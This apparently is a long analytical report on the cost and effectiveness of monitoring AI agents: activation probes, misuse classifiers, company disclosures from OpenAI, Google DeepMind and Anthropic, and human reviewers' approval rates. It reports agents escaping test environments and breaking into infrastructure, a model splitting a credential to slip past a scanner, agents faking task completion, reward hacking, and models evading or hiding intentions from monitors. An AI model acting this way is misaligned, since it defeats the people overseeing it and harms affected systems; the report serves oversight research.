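Even a probe that uses little computation can add a lot if it flags too many actions for a more computationally intensive monitor to check. In a separate test in which attackers planted instructions in the material the agents read, the probe flagged 2.8% of Gemma-4's actions and 16% of gpt-oss's. Based on the figures above, having Qwen3.8-27B check every flagged action would have added about 1.2 times the agent's own computation for Gemma-4 and 10 times for gpt-oss. Attacks were far more common in this test than in ordinary work, where the share of flagged actions should be lower.

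The researchers also tested software that acts on the flags. At the first flag in a run, it shifts the agent's activations away from those typical of violations while the agent writes the step again. At later flags, it sends the action to an approver before the action goes ahead. The share of Gemma-4's runs with a violation fell from 70% to 9%, and the agent still completed every permitted task. With gpt-oss, the share fell only from 78% to 60%.

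This takes human time. When a model acted as the approver and could pass unclear cases to a person, it passed on 25% of requests. Permitted tasks led to between 0.015 and 0.51 requests per run, depending on the agent. A million such runs would therefore send people between about 4,000 and 130,000 requests, which would take 60 to 2,100 hours at a minute each. Routine work should need less time, because these tasks all involved a sensitive action. However, the researchers tested the model approver only on recorded requests, not in live runs.

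### What happens when the activations aren't already available

Two other measurements from October 2026 show how much the cost depends on where the activations come from. In *MCAIR*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2026) built a probe to detect when agents report finishing a task but haven't. For example, an agent might fail to open the file it was asked to summarise and write a plausible summary from general knowledge. The probe combines activations from the first step, the last few steps and the current one, because the first step contains the original request and the later ones contain evidence of what the agent did.

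Once the activations were ready to use, computing the score took less than 0.2 milliseconds per model call. This excludes the time needed to copy the activations from the graphics processor that runs the model to the ordinary processor that runs the probe, so a working system would be somewhat slower.

For comparison, DeepSeek-V3.2 took 3.1 seconds and about 5,500 tokens to judge a full run. The probe's AUROC was between 0.91 and 0.93 for the three agents tested, and DeepSeek's was between 0.81 and 0.84 on the same full records. The probe had an advantage because it was trained on labelled runs and the judge was not. The judges were also old models by late 2026, and a current one might close much of the gap.

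The probe's false alarms would be a problem in ordinary use. About three-quarters of its flags were correct, but 29% of the runs in the dataset contained a false report. Those figures imply that it flagged roughly 11% of honest runs. If only one run in 100 contained a false report, about 93% of the probe's flags would be wrong.

Xu and colleagues also used the score to interrupt the agent and have it check its claims against the record. This reduced false reports from 80.9% to 19.7% for Qwen3-8B under instructions that pushed it to finish the task. Across all the instructions tested, it lowered total token use by 33% for Qwen3-8B and 21% for Gemma 3, because the agents gave up sooner on tasks they couldn't do. Operators can't count on this saving in general, because the researchers made every task in that experiment impossible to complete as requested.

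The second measurement comes from *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents*. Its monitor, DART, measures how far the model's activations have moved in an unsafe direction since the start of the conversation. DART ran separately from the agent, so each check put the whole conversation through the model again to recompute the activations. This took 0.14 to 0.56 seconds per step on a desktop computer. If DART had reused the activations from the agent's own run, each check would have taken about 0.02 milliseconds, which is at least 7,000 times faster.

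Running the monitor separately avoids changing the software that serves the agent, and the delay is tolerable for conversations of a few thousand tokens, the length the researchers tested. But a separate monitor has to re-read the transcript at every step, which for the 200-step run means putting 40.2 million tokens through a model as large as the agent. DART is still much faster than simulating what the agent might do next, which took 6.7 seconds per step when the researchers tried it.

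Length also affects what DART measures, because ordinary work moves the activations a little at every step and these movements add up. On a benchmark where attackers insert a few harmful instructions into normal runs, the basic version caught only 7% to 40% of attacks because this ordinary movement hid the signal. After the researchers removed the directions in which activations usually move during harmless runs, DART caught 60% to 85% with no false alarms. The runs averaged fewer than seven monitored segments, so it is unclear whether the correction would still work over hundreds of steps.

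DART was much weaker when the agent chose the harmful action itself, without an attacker steering it. Its AUROC for the better models was 0.65 to 0.71, compared with 0.94 for unauthorised actions in *The Agent Knew*. Timing may explain part of the difference, because DART reads the activations when new material arrives, before the agent has reasoned about what to do with it. The probe in *The Agent Knew* did little better than guessing, at 0.58, when it read the activations right after the agent had learned that an action was forbidden. A probe may therefore be unable to give a useful warning until the agent has nearly committed to an action.

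### Cheap first stages for detecting misuse

The best-known savings from probes come from systems that check for people misusing a model. Anthropic's constitutional classifiers look for requests and answers that could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Their overhead fell from about 23% to about 1% with two-stage review.

The first stage is a probe that reads activations from all layers of the model. It averages its scores over 16 consecutive tokens so one odd word doesn't trigger it. About 5.5% of exchanges go on to a second stage, which combines the probe's score with a separate classifier model's score. For the total added cost to stay near 1%, the second stage can add at most about 18% to the cost of the exchanges it checks.

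Combining the two scores also improved detection, because the probe and the classifier tended to make different mistakes. The system's refusal rate on ordinary traffic fell from 0.38% to 0.05%. Testers spent more than 1,700 hours trying to get around the safeguards and found no method that worked for every kind of dangerous question.

These results don't show that the classifiers would catch an agent that sabotages its own task. The classifiers check whether an exchange contains dangerous information, and an agent can delete a colleague's files without writing any. Even with a 0.05% chance of a wrongful refusal at each step, they would also interrupt about one in ten harmless 200-step runs.

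At about the same time, Google DeepMind developed probes for its Gemini models to detect people asking for help with cyberattacks. The main difficulty was long prompts. After training on short prompts, a simple probe that averages its scores over all tokens missed 99% of attacks in long ones.

Averaging scores across a whole prompt fails because harmless text dilutes the signal. Suppose 100 consecutive tokens each score 10 and the rest score zero. The average is 1 if the prompt has 1,000 tokens, but 0.01 if it has 100,000. Google DeepMind's best design takes a weighted average within each window of ten tokens and keeps the highest result. Here the result is 10 whatever the prompt's length. This probe missed only 3% of long attacks, although it was not trained on long prompts. Training on them would have cost 22 times as much.

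These probes were at least as accurate as Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small general model instructed to look for attacks, and cost less than a ten-thousandth as much. Sending about 8% of traffic on to Flash gave fewer errors than having Flash check everything. This is strong evidence for using a probe as a first stage, as OpenAI does with its own agents. But known tricks for getting around safeguards got past every method more than 1% of the time.

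Google DeepMind's probes read only what users send to the model, so they did not evaluate agents' actions. Using the highest score from any window would probably also cause more false alarms on an agent's 400,000-token record, because it contains many more windows than a typical prompt.

Goodfire, a company that sells probes, claims an even larger saving in money, with probes cutting the cost of monitoring a million exchanges from about $200,000 to $185. Its *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect when agents cheat to get a high score, and reports a clear internal signal that accompanies the cheating.

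That is a drop from 20 cents per exchange to about a fiftieth of a cent. The saving depends on what the probe replaces, and 20 cents is a lot to spend on checking one exchange, enough for Sonnet 5.5 to read 100,000 tokens. If an exchange has 2,000 tokens, Sonnet 5.5 could read a million exchanges for about $4,000, and Haiku 5.5 could do it for about $200, plus the small cost of writing the verdicts. Haiku might be much less accurate than a good probe, but on short exchanges it would cost nearly the same. Probes therefore have the clearest cost advantage on long records, or when they replace a large model that thinks at length.

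### New models, new behaviour and unexplained scores

A company that rents its agent's model usually depends on the provider to run a probe, but *The Agent Knew* describes a partial workaround. The researchers put one agent's text through a second, open model and trained a probe on the second model's activations. The probe's AUROC was 0.86 when Qwen3.8 processed gpt-oss's runs. The company loses most of the saving because it has to pay for the second model to process the text, although that model doesn't have to write anything.

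Labelled examples cost more than the probe itself. If a developer needs 1,000 labelled runs and each takes a person 15 minutes to label at $80 an hour, the labels cost $20,000. Having Sonnet 5.5 read 25,000 records of the example's length would cost the same. An operator with a million runs a day would recover the $20,000 in under an hour by using the probe instead of having Sonnet 5.5 read every run. An operator with 100 runs a day would need more than eight months, and by then it would probably have switched to a newer agent.

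A new model needs a new probe, because its activations have different meanings and often a different number of values. The developer can reuse some labels by running old transcripts through the new model. This should work fairly well for detecting dangerous requests, since the request is the same whichever model reads it. It's more doubtful for detecting an agent's own misbehaviour, because the new model would be processing decisions that another model made, and its activations might differ from those it has when it misbehaves itself.

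Even with the same model, a probe can fail on behaviour that was missing from its training. *The Agent Knew* left one category of violation at a time out of training, and the average AUROC on the missing category fell from 0.90 to 0.81. For rules about budgets and service limits, it fell from 0.97 to 0.64.

The original probe did worse on planted instructions. At a 10% false-positive rate, it flagged only 7% to 9% of the actions that attackers had induced, no better than flagging at random. The probe appears to detect actions that the model itself treats as forbidden, and the agents had mistaken the planted text for a request from their user. After retraining on 29 tasks that included such attacks, the probe flagged 88% to 89% of the induced actions. On unseen tasks, acting on the retrained probe's flags cut the success rate of attacks on Gemma-4 from 11.7% to 5.7%.

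Xu and colleagues saw the same pattern with false reports. When their probe for Qwen3-8B was trained without web research tasks, it did no better than chance on them (AUROC 0.50). Adding four labelled examples for each combination of instructions and outcome raised the AUROC to 0.84. Retraining takes few labelled examples once someone knows what is missing, but the operator first has to find examples of the new failure another way.

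Giving the detector information about the agent's surroundings may also help. *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States* examines agents in a simulated household and an online shop, where they could sometimes gain reward by cheating. It concludes that activations alone aren't enough to deal with such cheating, because the same internal tendency to cheat can be harmless or serious depending on whether there is anything to exploit.

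None of these experiments tested an agent that was trying to evade its probe. Other researchers have shown that training can teach a model to evade activation monitors. An agent trained to lower its probe score might keep misbehaving while its activations looked normal.

A probe's score also comes without an explanation. DART reports that one of its probes flagged 98% of harmless instructions placed in the same wrapping as an attack. The probe was mostly detecting that someone had inserted an instruction, and to a lesser extent that the instruction was harmful. Someone who sees a high score can't tell whether the instruction is harmful without reading the text.

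The probe can at least reduce how much there is to read. DART's largest change in score occurred at an inserted instruction about 80% of the time for five of the six models. If a probe on the 200-step run pointed to one step, Sonnet 5.5 could read the ten steps around it for 4 cents, compared with 80 cents for the whole record. Those ten steps would probably be enough to identify a single forbidden command, but a theft that the agent had prepared over the previous hundred steps could still require reading the whole record.

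## What companies report about monitoring their own agents

OpenAI first monitored its own agents with a strong model that read almost everything, and later added probes that run before the reading models. It has published more figures on this than its main rivals have, so its 2026 disclosures are useful for checking how monitoring costs change outside experiments.

### Seven alerts a day

By March 2026, OpenAI had spent five months monitoring the coding agents its staff use. Some of these agents can reach sensitive company systems, including the code and documentation of the safeguards meant to restrain them. The monitor was GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI's strongest model at the time. Within 30 minutes of a session ending, it read the whole conversation, including the agent's reasoning and the tool results, and assigned the conversation a category and a severity level.

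*OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) reports that less than 0.1% of the agents' traffic went unmonitored, and most of that came from unusual or local set-ups. The monitoring system had processed tens of millions of trajectories. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, and no real conversation reached the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for behavior such as coherent scheming.

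If "tens of millions" means 30 million, that is about 200,000 trajectories and seven moderate alerts a day. Having people spend one minute on each trajectory would have taken 500,000 hours, the full-time work of almost 600 people for the five months. Reviewing 1,000 alerts at 15 minutes each would take 250 hours, less than a third of one person's time over the same period.

Fifteen minutes is probably too little for these cases, which went to OpenAI's safety oversight and security response teams. At four hours per case, the reviews would have kept about five people busy. Staff may also have reviewed lower-severity cases, which the count of 1,000 excludes. This is still a very light load compared with the 30,000 alerts that a false-positive rate of 0.1% would have produced from the same traffic.

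A low number of alerts can mean that the agents behave well, that the monitor is accurate, or that OpenAI set a high bar for an alert. Many of the 1,000 alerts came from red-teaming, in which staff try to provoke bad behaviour, so there were fewer real problems than alerts.

OpenAI acknowledged that it couldn't yet confidently measure how many cases the monitor missed in real traffic. It reported that the monitor had flagged every interaction that employees reported separately, plus others that nobody had noticed. GovAI objects that flagging everything employees reported means little if employees catch only the obvious cases. The monitor also scored perfectly on a test in which an agent tries to sabotage code changes, but OpenAI said the test was in some ways easier than real use.

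The absence of top-level alerts therefore sets only a loose limit on how often serious cases occur. If the monitor recognised every serious case, the rule of three would put the upper limit at one in 10 million trajectories, or one case every 50 days at this volume. If it recognised half, the limit would be one case every 25 days. If a scheming agent could reliably fool the monitor, the absence of alerts would set no limit.

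Using the newest model as the monitor makes that last possibility harder to rule out, because many of the agents may have been copies of it. OpenAI also ran other monitors over each trajectory, including older models. This partly protects against a monitor that is lenient toward output from its own model, but each additional monitor has to read the trajectory again.

Any estimate of what all this reading cost is guesswork. At ten cents a trajectory, reading 30 million would cost $3 million, or $3,000 for each moderate alert. If half of the alerts came from red-teaming, the cost for each of the others would be $6,000. Reviewers' wages, at $80 an hour, would total $20,000 if each review took 15 minutes and $320,000 if each took four hours. On these assumptions, OpenAI spent far more on reading than on reviewing, as one would expect when a strong model reads everything and people review very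 little of it.

Cost per alert also leaves out what OpenAI learned from the alerts, and the lesson from one alert can prevent many later ones. In one case, an agent that had been denied access tried several ways around the restriction and split up a suspicious piece of code so that no single step looked wrong. Tarre reports that OpenAI traced this behavior partly to its own instructions to the agent, and that rewriting them made similar incidents rarer.

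### Sessions that last for days

Reviewing a session after it ends works well if sessions are short, but an agent that works for three days in one session isn't reviewed until those three days are over.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods. Once, when a scanner blocked an attempt that contained an access credential, the model broke the credential into pieces to disguise it and get it past the scanner. According to OpenAI, each step of such a run can look acceptable even though the company would never approve the result. OpenAI paused internal access to the model and built a monitor that follows the whole trajectory as the agent works. The monitor can pause a session and ask the user to review it.

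OpenAI then recreated a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low-severity. Another company might have given a higher rating to one of the missed cases, in which an agent tried and failed to log in to other employees' computing environments for no good reason.

This design also shifts some of the human work from a security team to the agent's user. Suppose a company runs 200,000 sessions a day and its monitor pauses 1% of them, each for two minutes of the user's attention. Its staff would spend about 67 hours a day on these pauses, none of which would show up in the security team's workload. OpenAI said it made the first version deliberately cautious and has since tuned it to interrupt people less.

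### The July incident and what 99.9% left out

In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing cybersecurity evaluations escaped their isolated test environment. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company had been monitoring the chain of thought in many of its largest training runs and in most internal use of coding agents, but not in these evaluations.

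The March figure of 99.9% was still accurate, because it covered internal coding traffic, which didn't include these evaluations. A coverage percentage doesn't measure activity outside its denominator, which is a good reason for companies to report coverage separately for each type of deployment, as GovAI has asked them to.

OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and large training runs because it considered them the most dangerous. Srikumar and Nguyen recommend roughly this approach of monitoring by risk. It failed in the way their critics would expect, because the serious incident happened somewhere the company had rated as safer.

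The lack of monitoring delayed detection. The agents regained internet access on July 8 and were running commands on Hugging Face's servers by July 11. OpenAI's first alert came on July 19, when a conventional security system detected unusual use of credentials. OpenAI later ran its chain-of-thought monitors on the records and concluded that its current system would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. But OpenAI had used the investigation's findings to improve the monitor's detection of this kind of behaviour, so the result may overstate the monitor's performance.

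An earlier alert might not have been enough either. An OpenAI team had seen some of the warning signs in late May, but the people who led the response to a related outage in early July didn't know how significant those signs were. More monitoring doesn't help much if alerts reach people who can't interpret them or who lack the authority to stop a run.

OpenAI also found a possible way to reduce the need for monitoring. In a test it built after the incident, models were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and software OpenAI uses for ChatGPT. These take little effort to add, but they defeat the purpose of an evaluation meant to show what a model can do without safeguards.

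### The cost of finding out afterwards

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the incident with Redwood Research. According to Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, the agents had left about 1,300 transcripts, often millions of tokens long, and about 1.2 million file fragments on a message board they had set up. METR spent roughly $400,000 on AI agents to do much of the reading.

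That comes to about $300 per transcript, including the work on the message board. If the average transcript had 2 million tokens, having Sonnet 5.5 read it once would cost $4. An investigation costs more because investigators keep returning to the same records with new questions and have to check the answers. According to METR's report, the agents it relied on were often unreliable.

Speed was also a constraint. METR repeatedly asked OpenAI to raise its processing limit, from 40 million tokens a minute to 400 million. Reading 1,300 transcripts of 2 million tokens each would take over an hour at the lower rate and less than seven minutes at the higher one. An hour is slow if every new question requires another reading.

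### The pause and the wider coverage

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company then paused reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is updated according to how well it scores, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI used the time to strengthen and test its research environments and to extend its monitoring. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold at the end of August.

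Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the pause was the first time OpenAI had stopped any of its AI development over safety concerns. The company told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face incident alone. It had also found on August 7 that an unreleased model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level of cybersecurity risk in its internal safety policy.

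Some of the work done during the pause was for monitoring, while much of it went into isolating test environments and restricting internet access. Overhead percentages don't include delays like this. A company can avoid stopping a training run to add monitoring if it builds the monitoring in from the start.

OpenAI now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at the level of GPT-5.6 Sol or above use tools. For Astra, it requires monitoring for all internal use with tools.

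Under the new system, OpenAI also aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors flagging worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, it pages its safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. An agent that takes a step every half-minute could therefore take about 120 more steps after being flagged before it is paused.

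Keeping one person on call in each of the three teams takes 504 hours of availability a week, even if nothing happens. This part of the staff time hardly grows with the agents' output, so it is highest per agent at companies that run few agents. The rule also means that a slow review of a false alarm can halt a training run.

### What the 20% measures

OpenAI said the new system uses computation equal to "roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored". Inference means running a model to produce output. Read literally, the 20% is relative to the computation that agents use in the monitored workloads, which excludes unmonitored workloads and the computation used to update a model during training.

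The 20% is a share of the computing used for monitored inference, so the increase in OpenAI's total computing depends on how much of that total is monitored. Suppose a company uses 1,000 units of computation before it adds any monitoring. Monitoring adds 50 units, or 5% of the original total, if 250 of the 1,000 are monitored inference, and ten units, or 1%, if only 50 are. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* notes that OpenAI didn't say how much of its total computing it monitors, so nobody outside the company can do this calculation with the real numbers.

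The 20% figure is also high for a system that starts with probes, which use almost no computation. At list prices, having an equally expensive model read every 200-step run once costs about 13% as much as running the agent. OpenAI's later stages therefore probably examine a large share of the traffic or do a lot of work on each case. If they examined 10% of the traffic, they would have to use, on average, twice as much computation as the agents they were checking.

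OpenAI said the monitoring overhead varies substantially across training and evaluation workloads. An average of 20% could come, for example, from an overhead of 10% on four-fifths of the computation and 60% on the rest. Cybersecurity evaluations could plausibly have some of the highest overhead, because an agent told to attack a test system will look suspicious much of the time. Another company's overhead might therefore be much higher than 20% if it mainly tests hacking skills, or much lower if its agents' work rarely looks suspicious.

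The total cost of monitoring could also grow while the 20% figure stays constant. OpenAI probably spent more on monitoring in August, even if its agents did no more work than before, because it started monitoring work that it hadn't monitored previously.

In August, an OpenAI spokesperson said the company wouldn't pass the cost on to customers because it came from internal research, according to The Next Web. OpenAI later extended this kind of monitoring to customers' agents.

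### The October design

In October, OpenAI described each layer of the system. Activation probes come first. A model-based reviewer then examines the cases the probes flag and a random 5% of the rest. The next layers are an investigative agent, a further stage of automated investigation and finally people.

The random 5% guards against blind spots in the probes, and it probably makes up most of what the reviewer reads. If the probes flag 1% of runs, about five out of six cases the reviewer sees come from the random sample. OpenAI could sample a smaller percentage as traffic grows if it only wants to discover blind spots, but it would have to keep reviewing the full 5% to catch the same share of the bad runs that the probes miss.

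The layers above the reviewer exist largely to save people's time. An investigative agent can look things up and follow leads, so it may be able to explain an odd command that a reviewer would have had to escalate. But each layer can also dismiss a real problem. OpenAI found large differences between monitor models when it tested them on recorded incidents, so a weak model in the wrong layer could dismiss problems that other layers had caught.

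OpenAI also replayed the July incident through the new system, which raised an alert after about 30 minutes. In July, the first alert came 11 days after the agents regained internet access. This is a large improvement, but the developers built the system knowing what had happened, and a new incident may look different. The replay also can't show whether the people on call would have understood the alert.

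OpenAI has used "30 minutes" to mean several things in its disclosures. In March, it was the time between the end of a session and its review. In August, it was both the target for issuing an alert and the time people had to rule out a false alarm. In October, it was the time it took to raise an alert in one replay. The repeated figure doesn't mean that the system's speed stayed the same, because the March version couldn't have raised an alert until the session was over.

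OpenAI also audits current traffic and has testers try to defeat the system. An audit can find cases that every layer missed, if the auditors recognise them.

Developers could reduce alerts by penalising a model in training whenever the monitor flags it, but they try to avoid this. The model might learn to hide its intentions instead of behaving better, as OpenAI found in earlier research. Anthropic modified one of its own training monitors for the same reason. Developers therefore still have to pay to review some alerts that they could easily have eliminated through training.

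### Monitoring customers' agents

OpenAI has also extended its monitoring for misaligned behaviour to customers who use GPT-6 Astra with tools. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, lists protection against misalignment "at scale" and protection against misuse among its safeguards for external use.

Astra may be expensive to monitor. OpenAI reports in its system card that Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra could sometimes avoid incriminating itself in its chain of thought and evade internal monitors on sabotage tasks. If the chain of thought reveals less, a company has to use stronger monitors or examine more of the agent's actions, and both raise the overhead.

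The work for human reviewers could grow too. At the March rate of one moderate alert per 30,000 trajectories, 10 million customer runs a day would produce about 330 alerts, or 83 hours of review at 15 minutes each. A large company could still manage that. But the March rate came from runs by OpenAI's own staff, and a reviewer with a question about an internal run can ask the colleague who started it. With a customer's agent, the reviewer may not know whether the customer wanted the agent to delete files, for example, and investigating means reading private material. The time per case and the share of cases that nobody can settle would probably both rise.

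### Google DeepMind's million tasks

Shah and Flynn reported in June 2026 that Google DeepMind had built a prototype that reviews coding agents' trajectories after the agents have acted and sends its findings to people. The team had used it to analyse a million coding tasks. At the assumed rate of 200,000 trajectories a day, OpenAI's monitor would process a million in five days.

The prototype classifies each flagged event using a list of threats that the team adapted from a standard catalogue of hackers' methods. Most flagged events involved no hostile intent. The agents had misunderstood their instructions or gone too far in trying to finish the task, which matches what OpenAI found in March.

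A reviewer who finds that an agent misread a request can suggest a clearer instruction or a tighter permission, which may prevent similar alerts and the cost of reviewing them. Google DeepMind used its findings to build a live monitor for Gemini Spark, another of its agents, that can respond to problems such as accidental data deletion. A large one-off analysis can therefore make continuous monitoring cheaper by showing which patterns to look for.

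A million tasks are still too few to learn much about the rarest failures. If a failure happens on average once in a million tasks, there is a 37% chance that a sample of this size contains no examples, and the monitor may miss any that it does contain.

Shah and Flynn name three measures of a monitoring system: the share of traffic it covers, the share of misaligned behaviour it catches and the time it takes to respond. They give no values or costs for these, but they expect monitoring to become more demanding. Google DeepMind's plan has four levels of detection and three of prevention and response, with higher levels applying as a model gets better at hiding its reasoning or doing harm. At the higher levels, reading the chain of thought is no longer sufficient and real-time blocking replaces delayed review. Srikumar and Nguyen quote Google as saying that containing and overseeing its agents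 will take "increasingly costly measures".

If so, falling token prices won't necessarily make oversight cheaper. A company could pay less per token its monitors read and still spend more on each run, because a more capable agent needs a more thorough check.

### Anthropic's gaps in coverage

Anthropic has disclosed more about gaps in its monitoring than about what the monitoring cost. In February 2026, its general risk report and its report on Claude Opus 4.6 both listed automatic offline monitoring of staff use of Claude Code and separate monitoring of pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code. In April, Anthropic said it hoped to improve its internal monitoring coverage.

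According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), offline monitoring still didn't cover all employees or all use of the company's sensitive computing clusters. In an incident that involved bypassing permissions, Anthropic couldn't confirm part of its account because there was no monitoring record to check. When coverage is low, the company can't rule out harm afterwards, even if none occurred.

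The same report disclosed a failure in a different kind of monitoring, the filters that stop people from getting help with biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* explains that a setting meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging of flagged messages for about 50,000 contractors. The case has little to do with agents' behaviour, since the contractors were chatting with models, but it shows how a company can repair a gap in coverage. Anthropic still had the raw transcripts and later had Claude Sonnet 5 review the contractors' messages.

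Such a repair can be cheap. If it involved 133 million messages of 500 tokens each, reading them at the price of Sonnet 5.5 would cost about $133,000, or a tenth of a cent per message. A late review can't stop what has already happened, but a company that keeps its transcripts can still find out what it missed. This is a strong reason to store all of them, even when the company can't afford to read them all.

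Anthropic's largest monitoring gap, like OpenAI's, was in evaluations. In July, it reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during evaluations run in another company's environment. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company's earlier security work had missed evaluations, especially those run by third parties. The company had monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time, but had mostly just run automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards.

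Anthropic briefly paused its internal cybersecurity evaluations and stopped some of its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. It built a classifier that blocks attempts to escape a test environment before the action runs, ends the task and alerts a person. It also extended offline monitoring to most other internal use of its most advanced agents. The account doesn't include how much computing power these measures use. Anthropic's reduction in computing overhead from 23% to about 1% applies to classifiers for misuse in conversations, so it can't be used to estimate the overhead of these measures or be fairly compared with OpenAI's 20%.

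Anthropic gives some evidence about how much work falls on human reviewers, from a related kind of review. Its automated tools check the environments in which it trains models, looking for tasks that reward cheating or can't be solved. A person has to decide about each flagged case. By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could vet them. It froze all changes for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments in use during that time.

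Its reviewers had also dismissed some of the automated tools' correct flags as false positives, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. This is more worrying than OpenAI's seven alerts a day. More than one case in ten needed a decision, which made human review the bottleneck.

### Whether the figures are comparable

The table lists what each company has reported about the coverage of its monitoring.

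| Company and date (2026) | Activity | Reported coverage |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, March | Internal coding agents | Over 99.9% |
| Google DeepMind, June | Coding agents, in a prototype | One million tasks, share of traffic not given |
| OpenAI, August | Tool-using training and evaluations at Sol level or above, and all internal tool use by Astra | Required for all |
| Anthropic, August | Internal use of its most advanced agents | "Most" |

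Anthropic's "most" describes a wider range of activity than OpenAI's 99.9%, so it is not necessarily a worse result. OpenAI's March figure might also have fallen to "most" if it had included evaluations.

The companies also use different units. OpenAI counts trajectories and conversations, and Google DeepMind counts tasks. One company might log a programmer's full day of work with an agent as a single long trajectory, while another might log it as 20 short ones. If each problem set off one alert, the second company would report an alert rate 20 times lower for the same agents and the same problems.

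Severity is even harder to compare. One company may rate an attempt to log in to a colleague's environment as a low-severity event, while another treats it as a security incident. A company that rates events leniently will report fewer serious cases and need fewer reviewers, so its agents will seem safer and its oversight cheaper.

An outsider would need the total spending on monitoring and the number of alerts that turned out to be real to calculate the cost per case caught. OpenAI has published an alert count for one system and an overhead percentage for a later one with wider coverage, so the two figures can't be combined to calculate that cost. Even the companies don't know how many cases they miss. They can estimate the number by planting attacks, but GovAI points out that this works only if the attacks resemble what a misaligned agent would really do. The July incidents suggest that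 realistic attacks are hard to design, because neither company had been closely monitoring the place where its models caused the most trouble.

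## Studies of the people who review agents' work

Every company that monitors agents with models still relies on people to settle the hard cases. A person reading 250 words a minute would need 20 hours to read the 400,000-token record of the 200-step run. At $80 an hour, that would cost $1,600, or 2,000 times as much as a single reading by Sonnet 5.5. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users spend the same amount of time, 20 hours, with the tool in an average week.

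*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) estimates how long the company's employees would need to read everything their agents write, at 250 words a minute. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) gives the figures by department, at the same reading speed.

| Department | Hours to read one person's weekly agent output | Share of a 40-hour week |
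|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 | 30% |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | 65% |
| Finance and accounting | 43 | 108% |
| Engineering and research | 424 | 1,060% |

A week has only 168 hours, so an engineer reading around the clock would still fall behind. The estimate also leaves out tool results. In the 200-step example, the agent writes only a quarter of the record. If the engineers' sessions are similar, reading the complete records would take about 1,700 hours a week per engineer, the full-time work of more than 40 people. Sonnet 5.5 could read the same week of records for about $68.

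People therefore review agents' work in narrower ways, by approving single actions, responding to alerts or checking the finished result. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) similarly divides oversight into steering an agent, monitoring it in real time and auditing it afterwards.

### Approving single actions

Claude Code users approve 97% of the permission prompts they see, according to Anthropic. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* cites an earlier figure of 93%. These rates don't prove that people have stopped paying attention, because a careful reviewer would also approve nearly every request if nearly all of them were harmless.

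Anthropic tested attention more directly by paying 1,053 professional testers to join a coding study. Partway through each session, the research vendor replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. They caught 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. The classifier behind Claude Code's automatic mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

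The classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and testers blocked six that the classifier allowed. Together they caught 943, or 89.6%, about half a percentage point more than the classifier caught alone. Testers caught about 5% of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, which was below their usual rate. This figure is rough because it rests on only six catches, but it suggests that some commands were hard for both people and the classifier to judge.

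Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic calls this kind of decline "approval fatigue." Some of the drop may come from differences between testers, since those who click quickly reach their fiftieth prompt sooner.

The testers weren't working on their own projects, and people might check more carefully when their own database is at risk. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it published the study when it made the classifier the default. Its data from real use support the same conclusion but are weaker evidence. Among sessions that its safety systems had already flagged, 6.3% of the manually approved ones contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in automatic mode. The people using each mode may have been doing different kinds of work.

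An approval rate of 97% covers only the permission prompts that users still receive, and many users have chosen to receive fewer. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. In *Lessons From Millions of Agent Interactions*, Tom W. relays an Anthropic figure that even among new users, about 20% of sessions ran with full automatic approval.

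If a run produces 60 prompts, the user needs five minutes to answer them at five seconds each, or an hour at a minute each. For 1,000 runs a day, that's 83 hours or 1,000 hours of users' time. If ten of those runs contained one dangerous command each, users who performed like the testers would catch one or two of the ten commands.

### Responding to alerts

An alert gives the reviewer a reason to look closely, but Srikumar and Nguyen present the experience of security analysts, who have long worked with alerts, as a warning. They write that analysts face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and that 71% of professionals in security operations centres (the teams that watch a company's systems for attacks) experience burnout.

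The 71% figure is of little use for planning. Srikumar and Nguyen don't name the survey behind it, and burnout in surveys can mean anything from occasional exhaustion to illness. Night shifts and understaffing can also cause burnout, so the number of alerts may not be the main cause. Most importantly, the figure doesn't measure how many real attacks the analysts miss.

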